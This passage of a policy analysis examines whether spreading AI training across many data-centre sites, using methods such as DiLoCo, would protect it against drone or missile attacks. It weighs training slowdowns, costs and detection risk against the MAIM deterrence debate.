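Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in spreading training across sites. Its Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and a dedicated network connects it to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin so that both can work on one training job. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company spread the work because it needed more land and power than one place could offer.

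Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says the company added more than 120,000 fibre miles across the United States in a year. A fibre mile is one mile of a single strand, and a cable holds many strands. Epoch AI's ring would need about 240 strands all the way round, or some 720,000 fibre miles, about six times what Microsoft added that year. Microsoft has published no figure for how much slower the linked sites are than a single site of the same size. It says the network lets them finish jobs in weeks that would otherwise take several months, but that gain presumably comes from using more chips.

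### Synchronising every few dozen steps

Low-communication training needs much less network capacity between sites. In DiLoCo, the best-known family of methods, every site starts from the same weights and trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data. After a set number of steps, called H, each site calculates the change in its weights. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared starting weights, and start the next round from the result.

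If H is 24, a trillion-weight model has to send its 16 terabits only once every 24 steps. Sending them over two minutes takes about 133 gigabits per second, a twenty-fourth of the earlier figure. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates training a 671-billion-weight model. In that simulation, synchronising every 100 steps cut the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy half the time from 324 gigabits per second to 4.3.

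Lines between sites need somewhat more capacity as the number of sites grows. When *n* sites pass data round a ring, each link carries 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the load it would carry with two sites. The load on each link is 133 gigabits per second for two sites, 240 for ten and 264 for a hundred. Engineers can cut this to a quarter by rounding each number sent to four bits.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's most developed version. The system divides the chips into units, each with its own copy of the model, and divides the model into 24 fragments. At each step the units send their versions of one fragment to a central synchroniser, which averages the versions it receives and returns the result about two steps later. The units keep computing in the meantime, so they spend almost no time waiting.

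Google tested this with a 12-billion-weight model and eight units in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the company's own summary, reports that the lines between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that the run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Transfer times explain most of the speedup. Sending a full correction for this model, which is 192 gigabits, would take 38 to 96 seconds at every step, whereas a single fragment takes 2 to 4 seconds and is sent while the chips work.

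The dispersed units ran at about the same speed as units in one data centre. This result is more useful than the comparison with conventional training, which the researchers call "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved much bigger lines. The summary also contrasts 0.84 gigabits per second for dispersed training with 198 for conventional training. Both figures are simulated for a 5-billion-weight model, and the lower one includes four-bit rounding, which was not applied to the conventional run. Without the rounding, the lower figure would be 3.3.

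### How much learning is lost

Sites that train separately move the weights in different directions. Douillard and colleagues found that the movements of different units were almost at right angles. The average of eight such movements is only about a third as long as each one, so much of each unit's progress cancels out. Google's method compensates by averaging the lengths and directions separately.

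Researchers measure the damage by the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On the curve Charles and colleagues fitted to their conventional runs, lowering the loss by 1 percent required a model about 11 percent larger and about 23 percent more computation. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was when they trained with DiLoCo, synchronising every 30 steps. The last column gives the extra computation needed to make up for the difference with eight copies.

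| Weights in the model | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies | Extra computation, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 123% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 42% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 26% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for dispersing very large runs, but with four copies it was the same at 10 billion weights as at 2.4 billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models predicted that four copies would beat conventional training by about 0.4 percent at 10 billion weights, but they did 0.3 percent worse. The researchers did not tune the settings for the largest models, which may explain some of the gap. Extended to a trillion weights, the same curves predict that eight copies would beat conventional training by 3 percent,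 which is hard to believe.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the same experiments. It estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5, and that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run. Its 50 percent penalty for eight copies is higher than 26 percent partly because it uses DiLoCo with a single copy as the baseline, which did slightly better than conventional training. Both estimates lie on one curve, which gives about 14 percent more computation for two copies, 57 percent more for ten and 145 percent more for a hundred.

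Google's newer results are better. With eight units and models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, average scores on text tests were within a point of those from conventional training. Scores on tests with images were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower across the three sizes. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data, eight units did slightly better than conventional training on both kinds of test. Sixteen units did somewhat worse than eight on tests with images.

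Very few experiments have used close to a hundred copies. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested up to 128 and substantially narrowed the gap to conventional training by averaging the copies differently. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, changed the method each copy uses to update its weights, and reduced the penalty at 96 copies by as much as 6 percent of the loss. By the conversion above, 6 percent matches the gain from more than tripling the computation, so the older methods must have been very wasteful with that many copies of a small model. Quality still falls as copies are added with the new methods, but it falls less with larger models and more data.

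Other work tackles the waiting. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, overlap the whole exchange with computing and avoid the out-of-date corrections that spoiled earlier attempts. All of these experiments fall far short of a trillion weights:

| Experiments | Largest model | Most copies | Size compared with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 12 billion weights | 16 | One eightieth |
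| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 8 | One hundredth |
| Horoi and colleagues | 1 billion | 128 | One thousandth |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 96 | One two-thousandth |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 16 | One two-thousandth |

The runs with the most copies did not always train the largest models. Google's 16 units, for instance, trained a model with 2 billion weights. Some volunteer networks have trained bigger models over the internet, and in December 2025 one was training a model with 72 billion weights. But Epoch AI calculated that the largest finished runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs.

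### Building many sites

Epoch AI's network is cheap because its sites are large and few. A hundred sites 200 kilometres apart would need a ring of 20,000 kilometres. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, digging alone would cost about $1.1 billion, or around 2 percent of the $50 billion or more that a gigawatt of AI computing costs. The ring would still be fast enough to synchronise a trillion-weight model at every step. A signal would take 100 milliseconds to go round it, and two or three fibre pairs could carry the data in another 150 milliseconds.

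Each site also needs its own power connection, guards, technicians and spare parts, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much this adds to the cost. Epoch AI expects permits to be a bigger problem than money, because the sites and the cables between them would fall under many authorities. Small sites can get power sooner, however. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 megawatts or more, and a gigawatt divided among ten sites would need only 100 megawatts at each.

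Splitting up an existing cluster would cost far more than building new capacity in several places. Analysts think a gigawatt of chips could earn $5.3 billion a month. If moving the chips kept them idle for three months, the company would lose about $16 billion, nearly 40 times the cost of Epoch AI's network.

### Failed chips, lost sites and cut cables

Conventional training is fragile even when nobody is attacking it, because one broken chip can hold up all the others. Engineers track the effect with goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training work. Douillard and colleagues modelled clusters in which each chip failed about once a year:

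| Independent units | Goodput with 150,000 chips | Goodput with 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

Dividing 2.4 million chips into eight units would double the useful work they do. That gain would outweigh any of the learning penalties measured with eight copies of a model of more than a few hundred million weights. But the estimate rests on an assumed failure rate, and Google's real experiments used only thousands of chips. A company could also get the same benefit by dividing a single campus into eight units, so the gain is no reason to put the units in different states.

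Distance matters when an attack destroys a whole site. Suppose a 90-day run is half finished and no spare chips are available. If one of two sites is lost, the remaining 45 days of work take 90 days. Losing one of ten sites adds 5 days, and losing one of a hundred adds about 11 hours. In Google's tests, the surviving units kept training after whole units dropped out. In a conventional run, losing a unit would stop the others, and engineers would have to restart from a checkpoint with fewer chips.

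A unit that returns after a long absence copies its weights and running totals from a healthy one. For a trillion-weight model at two bytes per number, that is about 48 terabits, which takes six minutes to send over a line of 133 gigabits per second. The other units can keep working for the first two minutes but would have to wait for the other four, a trivial loss.

The central synchroniser could be a weak point. It runs on ordinary processors and is split into as many parts as there are units, and Google's design relies on those parts surviving when a unit fails. That is reasonable protection against broken chips, but a missile that hit a building containing part of the synchroniser would probably force a restart from a checkpoint, unless the company kept a second copy elsewhere.

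Fibre links are as obvious a target as the railways were in Germany. Nobody can guard thousands of kilometres of cable, and long-distance lines need amplifiers about every 80 kilometres, often in small huts. If one link in a ring is cut, data can still go the other way round, though the exchange may take twice as long. Two cuts divide the sites into separate groups. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single failed link can abort a whole synchronisation even in standard DiLoCo. Its method lets sites average their weights in pairs, so a missed exchange only makes the copies of the model less similar. It was tested on models of up to about 1.5 billion weights.

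Repair crews can usually fix a cut land cable within a day, but that is a long time in training. In tests of DiLoCo, sites worked alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which is about 42 minutes at five seconds a step. A site cut off for 12 hours would miss more than 8,000 steps. It would do better to switch to other work and copy the current weights when the line reopened.

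Low-communication training could switch to ordinary data routes if its dedicated fibre were cut, an advantage that German factories did not have. A run that synchronises at every step needs tens of terabits per second, and no ordinary route could replace its fibre. A run that needs 133 gigabits per second, or 33 with four-bit rounding, could move to leased commercial lines. Because there are many such lines, an attacker would have to cut a site off from almost every network that served it. Engineers would need to have prepared the software for the switch, because changing how often the sites synchronise also changes how the model learns.

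### Work that is easy to disperse

Dispersal has little effect on serving users, because a small group of chips in one building can answer each request and sites answering different users don't need to communicate. Experiments on small models also fit at one site.

Much of reinforcement learning is nearly as easy to spread out. In it, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Any site with a recent copy of the model can generate attempts and send them back as text, which is very little data. The copy can be two to five updates old without much harm.

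According to Epoch AI, the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 machines. Writing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights, so about 80 percent of the computing was easy to disperse. INTELLECT-2 had 32 billion weights. A much larger model would need more capable sites, but the division of labour would be similar.

Pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, is harder to disperse. It is hardest when a single copy of the model is split between sites, because the chips that share a copy constantly exchange results. Every estimate in the next table therefore assumes that each site or group of sites holds a complete copy.

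### The range of slowdowns

The table shows how much longer one large pre-training run would take across dispersed sites than at a single site with the same total computing power. None of the figures comes from a run at frontier scale.

| Sites | Synchronising at every step over large dedicated lines | Low-communication training over smaller lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 5% (estimated) | 0 to 15%. Measured: no penalty at 10 billion weights |
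| 10 | Up to 5% (estimated from Epoch AI's design for 23 sites) | 0 to 60%. Measured with eight copies: 26% at 2.4 billion weights, little or none in Google's tests at 9 billion |
| 100 | 5 to 10% (estimated, allowing for more breakdowns) | About 150% with a hundred separate copies (estimated), 0 to 60% if fast lines join the sites into ten groups |

The upper figures in the right-hand column come from Epoch AI's rule and probably overstate the penalty for very large models, since measured penalties mostly shrink as models grow. For ten sites, a penalty of roughly 5 to 30 percent seems most likely. For a hundred sites, grouping would matter more than the choice of method, because sites a short distance apart could synchronise at every step and count as one copy of the model. Each group would then depend on its local cables.

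A slower pre-training run need not slow everything a company does. Judging by how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024 and 2025, large final runs probably use less than a quarter of a company's computing. If a company used a quarter of its computing for such runs and dispersal made them 30 percent longer, it would need 7.5 percent more computing to do the same work. If dispersal made them 60 percent longer, it would need 15 percent more. That is equivalent to losing 13 percent of its capacity, the same share of potential output that the German aircraft industry probably lost to dispersal.

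## Whether states would disperse AI clusters under threat

A government that feared an attack on its AI clusters would probably spread out some of its new ones and leave the existing ones where they are. Dispersal makes sense only if an attack is fairly likely or if dispersal slows development only a little. If there is a one-in-five chance in a given year of an attack that shuts a site for six months, a developer should give up at most about 8 percent of its output for protection. In a close race, it could lose the lead by giving up even that much.

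The argument for dispersal depends on four claims: rivals could attack large clusters and would want to, spreading the clusters out would reduce the damage, avoiding that damage would be worth slower training, and companies or governments would act before an attack came.

### Whether a rival would attack

Iran showed in 2026 that a state at war will hit data centres within its reach. RUSI suggests that one motive was to harm Gulf governments that had courted American technology companies. It adds that a data centre serving both soldiers and civilians can be a lawful target, though an attacker can rarely tell how much of it the enemy uses. The weapons were cheap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, costs $20,000 to $50,000. A hundred would cost at most $5 million, a ten-thousandth of the price of a gigawatt site.

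Most of the largest clusters are in the United States, and the Modern War Institute thinks their location on home territory shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Anyone who bombed one would be attacking a nuclear power at home and would need a very strong reason.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that superintelligence would be such a reason. By this they meant AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that was the only one to have it might overpower all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing. Fear of sabotage would discourage any state from trying to build it first. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear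 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of deterrence and argue that an "intelligence recursion" should trigger sabotage. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems do AI research without human help, so a small lead quickly becomes a decisive one.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. AI progress is gradual, so a rival would struggle to say which step justified an attack, and the attack might fail or start a nuclear war. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that deterrence works without precise red lines, since nobody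 has taken down the US power grid to test it. But that threat also protects American data centres, so it gives more support to Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that China would strike one.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also doubted the plan. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the original proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later summed up their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The point about hundreds of targets is convincing for a whole country's computing but much weaker for a single company. SpaceXAI, for example, had about nine-tenths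 of its computing at two sites at the end of 2025.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. These estimates imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and about a 25 percent chance that the United States also backs down.

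That figure covers the whole race, so if the risk were spread evenly over five years, it would be about 10 percent a year. The figure is one analyst's judgement. It includes cyberattacks, so the chance of a bomb or drone attack on an American cluster is presumably much lower. RAND researchers who examined six ways AI could lead to a major war thought that AI probably would not lead to one.

### What dispersal would protect against

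Delaney ranks the possible attacks from cyberattacks, through unattributed sabotage, assassinations and conventional missiles, to nuclear strikes. He thinks the likelihood falls sharply along the list. Dispersal helps most against the attacks in the middle. If the compute were split among ten sites, a missile, or saboteurs who damaged a transformer or cut a cable, would stop only one of them. A cyberattack on software shared by all ten sites could stop every one. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could ruin electronics across the continent, however far apart the sites were.

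Using different types of chips, run by different organisations, protects against cyberattack better than spreading them out does. *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that saboteurs would find it hard to reach such a varied set of chips. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. The essay concludes that sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it. In the war games its author has taken part in, both sides sabotaged each other and continued more slowly.

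Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion about physical attacks. Owners can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere, and distributed training would make AI development less dependent on any one place. In a later review, Delaney gives more weight to the current situation, in which computing is very centralised and fairly easy to destroy. The United States could harden or distribute its computing, but the effort might give China time to catch up.

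The protection dispersal offers depends as much on how many sites an attacker could hit as on how many there are. The Carnegie Endowment reports estimates that Iran had 2,500 to 4,000 ballistic missiles, each costing about $1 million to $2 million. Firing ten at each of ten sites would take 100 missiles and cost at most $200 million. A nearby enemy with an arsenal that size could therefore attack all ten, so ten sites in the Gulf would offer little more protection than one. An attacker on another continent has far fewer conventional weapons that can reach the target, so a more reasonable guess is that it could hit two of the ten.

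### Whether satellites would find the sites

Big AI sites are easy to find. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 100-megawatt site has to shed about 100 megawatts through outdoor fans or cooling towers. Epoch AI already estimates the size of sites from this equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centres as costly to conceal, and Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about clusters. An attacker would find ten 100-megawatt sites about as soon as one gigawatt site.

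Much smaller sites could be hidden among ordinary data centres. The Modern War Institute counts more than 10,000 of these worldwide. A conventional one can use 20 megawatts or more, and from above that much heat looks the same whether it comes from AI chips or ordinary servers. A gigawatt of AI chips would fill 50 sites of 20 megawatts, each with only about 200 racks, since AI racks draw over 100 kilowatts each.

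Satellite photographs alone would probably not identify the 50 sites, but spies, permit records, chip deliveries and leaks from employees might. China could keep the sites hidden more easily than the United States, where planning applications are public. German aircraft firms were better hidden after the summer of 1944 than either country's AI companies are likely to be, because Allied intelligence had few ways to find out what a textile mill was making.

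Hiding the sites would also be far less efficient than dispersing them openly. Laying new high-capacity fibre to every site would reveal the network, so the sites would have to use ordinary lines and synchronise only occasionally. By Epoch AI's rule, which probably overstates the penalty for very large models, 50 separate copies would need more than twice the computing of a centralised run. The developer would lose about 53 percent of its output every year to avoid an attack that might cause a 50 percent loss once. A secret network makes sense only for a government that expects repeated attacks, or for work that the sites can do without exchanging much data.

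The work that MAIM is meant to deter falls into that second group. A fleet of AI researchers is largely copies of a finished model running experiments, and most of that work is as easy to disperse as serving users. A state could spread an intelligence recursion over dozens of sites with little loss of speed. It would still need large clusters to train each new generation of models, so attacks on those clusters would slow the recursion but not stop the research.

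### The break-even

Suppose an attack comes during a year with probability *p* and would cost a concentrated site a fraction *f* of the year's output. The site can then expect to produce 1 − *pf* of a full year's output. If the same chips stand at *n* sites and the attacker hits *k* of them, the attack costs only *fk/n*. Dispersal also costs a fraction *s* of output every year, whether or not anyone attacks, so expected output is (1 − *s*)(1 − *pfk/n*). Setting the two equal gives the largest slowdown worth accepting:

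*s* = *pf*(1 − *k/n*) ÷ (1 − *pfk/n*)

With *p* = 0.2, *f* = 0.5, *k* = 2 and *n* = 10, this is 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8 percent. Losing 8 percent of output makes a training run about 9 percent longer. If the attacker could hit five of the ten sites, the figure would fall to about 5 percent, and if it could hit all ten, dispersal would have no benefit.

An *f* of 0.5 fits a site that is out of action for six months, which is an optimistic estimate for rebuilding a gigawatt site. The table shows how likely an attack must be in a given year before dispersal pays, if two of the ten sites are hit:

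| How much longer training takes | Site out for six months | Site out for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 55% | 27% |
| 60% | 86% | 43% |

Large dedicated fibre lines might keep the slowdown from dispersal to 5 percent. At an annual risk of 10 percent, the rough figure from Delaney's estimates, this would be worthwhile if the site took a year to rebuild, but not quite if it took six months. Low-communication training, with a likely slowdown of 5 to 30 percent at ten sites, would usually not be worthwhile.

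Insurance prices give another estimate of the risk. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where companies build data centres, cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold in 2026, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that premium buys a year's cover, insurers expect to pay out less than 5 percent of the insured value a year, because the premium must also include their profit. Substituting 5 percent for *pf* gives a break-even of 4 percent of output. By that measure, dispersal would barely be worthwhile even in a region where drones had recently hit data centres. The true break-even is somewhat higher, because insurance covers buildings and equipment but not the computing lost while they are out of use.

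The calculation overstates the benefit of dispersal by treating all computing as equally valuable. A company that lost a site would stop its least valuable work first, so an attack would do less harm than *f* implies. The calculation also overstates the slowdown from dispersal, which affects only large training runs. If these are a quarter of the work and take 30 percent longer, the break-even risk for a six-month outage drops from 55 percent to 17 percent.

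### Why a race changes the answer

A developer in a race may care less about its average output than about staying ahead. It would then not treat a possible loss and a certain delay as equivalent, even if both delay it equally on average. Suppose a developer has a year's work to do and a two-month lead. All its computing is at one site, and there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that shuts the site for six months. If it spreads its computing evenly across ten sites, an attack would shut two of them for six months, and the developer would lose 1.2 months of work.

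| | If nobody attacks | If a rival attacks | Chance of staying ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind | 80% |
| Ten sites, 5% slower | 1.4 months ahead | 0.2 months ahead | 100% |
| Ten sites, 10% slower | 0.8 months ahead | 0.4 months behind | 80% |
| Ten sites, 20% slower | 0.4 months behind | 1.6 months behind | 0% |

If dispersal makes training take 5 percent longer, the developer is guaranteed to keep its lead. At 10 percent dispersal brings no benefit, and at 20 percent the rival wins the race even without an attack. With a five-month lead, the same developer could accept a 30 percent increase in training time and still be ahead after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap were still that large, American developers could disperse a good deal and stay ahead. In a closer race, they would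 probably risk training at one site.

Gambling on one giant site is also attractive to a company because others would share the loss. If a strike ended the United States' lead, the whole country would suffer, but the company would have benefited from faster training until then.

Dispersal could also change the chance of an attack. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines promises not to attack with resilience, including hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI sites. He argues that nuclear peace held during the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes part of the system. A later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also puts resilience ahead of winning the race.

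Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and advise states to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation. A state that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its rivals' fears. In a reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article, one of the original proposal's authors went further, suggesting that states might agree to centralise their computing even after they no longer needed to. The essay for MIRI proposes moving the red line back to chip production or to large concentrations of computing, because rivals could monitor those more easily than AI capabilities. A state that scattered its chips would make a red line on large concentrations much harder to enforce.

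In the example with a 20 percent risk of attack, the break-even would rise only from 8 to 10 percent of output if dispersal removed the danger, and would fall to 4 percent if dispersal tripled the danger to 60 percent. These effects are modest for computing alone. A change in the danger of attack matters far more to the people who would live through the attack and its aftermath, and a government ought to give that more weight than the output of its clusters.

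Both sides may be right about different circumstances. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND authors, stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, whether or not they are right. A rival would have little reason to fear ten ordinary data centres that a company announced years in advance. If the same company moved its chips to unmarked buildings just as its models began to automate research, the rival could easily take it for the bid for AI dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent. This favours dispersing early and openly, though the rival would then know where every site was.

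Hendrycks and Khoja also want deterrence to slow training. They argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it, leaving less for research. If the threat of sabotage made the United States and China both disperse and lose 10 percent of their output, each would think it had given up output for safety, and the race would slow without any attack.

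### Power, cost and speed

Companies already have a reason to spread out their data centres, because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. To avoid waiting for the grid, many companies generate their own power from gas, which works well for sites of a few hundred megawatts but is difficult at gigawatt scale. Suppliers also deliver small turbines sooner than large ones.

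Local politics also gives companies a reason to disperse. Brookings notes that some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centres and that several states are considering them. A company with projects in ten counties loses less if one of them imposes a moratorium, but it has to win approval in all ten.

Small sites lose some economies of scale, but the loss is limited because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the capital cost and sell for much the same price everywhere. If ten small sites cost a quarter more than one large site for buildings, power and cooling, the total would rise by about 5 percent, or $2.5 billion on a gigawatt costing $50 billion. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million per 100 megawatts, or $5.5 billion for the same gigawatt, so a company should be willing to build ten smaller sites if it could open them a year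 sooner.

Even so, companies are planning enormous campuses. The Modern War Institute lists projects of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, and a proposed site in Utah would have its own gas pipeline and 9-gigawatt power station. A company that can secure enough land and fuel for such a campus avoids the delays that lead others to spread their chips across several sites, and can keep all its chips on one fast network. Commercial pressure will probably produce a handful of very large sites joined by fibre, as Microsoft's are, rather than dozens of small ones. Ten one-gigawatt sites would limit the damage from a single attack, but they would be too conspicuous to hide.

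When the danger is local, companies can move abroad instead. Before the war, the United Arab Emirates was the most profitable of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared. They estimate that a long conflict, with a year's delay and higher insurance, would drop it to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States. They recommend spreading data centres among allied democracies, partly because a network is more resilient than a single site. But a site abroad depends on a foreign government's laws and defences. Brookings warns that host countries could use the sites as leverage in a dispute or compel companies to disclose data.

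### Air defence and hardening

Defending one big site can be cheaper than defending several smaller ones. A Patriot air-defence battery costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles, about 2 percent of the cost of a gigawatt site. Splitting that site into ten would require ten batteries, raising the share to about 20 percent. Senator Green likewise argued in 1951 that compact industrial areas were easier to defend.

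Even if air defences shot down 95 percent of 200 attacking drones, ten would get through. The 200 drones would cost at most $10 million, and the interceptors could cost many times that. Iran could build perhaps thousands more drones a month, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and enough of them at once can saturate a defence. Brookings judges that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defence are all costly and may still fail against sustained attacks by cheap drones or against damage to the power supply. In wartime, a government might well use its interceptors to protect its own cities and bases first.

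An underground cluster would face the same difficulties that Daimler-Benz met at Neckarelz, since it would still need power and cooling from outside. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation would take about 36,000 tonnes of water a day, and the cooling towers would have to stand on the surface, where an enemy could bomb them instead of the chips. The Week's *Data centers* reports that some companies are building server farms in nuclear-hardened bunkers, at added cost and complexity. Such a bunker could hold copies of finished models and checkpoints, which take up little space and produce little heat.

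Spare parts may be the best value. If a site kept its own replacement transformers elsewhere, an attack that would have closed it for a year might close it for six months. At a 20 percent risk of such an attack, the spares would save about 10 percent of a year's output on average. A handful of large transformers might cost $100 million, about 0.2 percent of the site's price. Spare transformers would not help if the chips were also destroyed, but the drones that hit the Gulf sites caused much of their disruption by cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems.

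### Whether anyone would act in time

Since the Gulf strikes, several analysts have called for dispersal. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, want governments to prioritise geographic dispersion and treat data centres as critical infrastructure. An opinion article in Computer Weekly calls for small, hardened sites spread over a wide area, so that operators could lose one without losing the network. Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, says operators may move to small data centres but warns that these are harder to build, more expensive to run and less effective. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, which quotes him, argues that cloud companies could cut those costs by designing their software for scattered sites from the start.

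Their advice is mostly about cloud services, where each site can hold its own copy of the data and serve its own customers. It is sound for that work, but it applies to training only if the slowdown from dispersal is small, and they do not try to estimate that slowdown.

Officials seem to have done little about the threat to data centres. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London who studies infrastructure whose loss would be felt worldwide, told Fortune in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way." Balents's *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (2026) found the same five months later. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that Congress address the physical security of data centres in the same framework that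 would speed up their construction.

The United States can still choose where to put most of its future computing capacity, because much of it has not been built. If Anthropic nearly doubled its capacity in 2027, as forecast, and put everything new at dispersed sites, almost half of its computing would be dispersed within a year without moving any existing chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that the building boom makes this an especially important time to protect AI data centres. But projects that will open next year already have land and power contracts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to operation, so a decision made after a crisis began would have little effect for about two years.

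China's government could order dispersal more easily, because it can direct investment and override local opposition. But China has fewer chips, with about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025 against about three-quarters for the United States, so losing a tenth of its output would hurt it more in a race. American companies have enough chips to absorb such a loss, but Washington would have to pay or compel them to accept a slowdown. Its dispersal policy of the 1950s, which relied on tax relief and exempted existing plants, changed very little.
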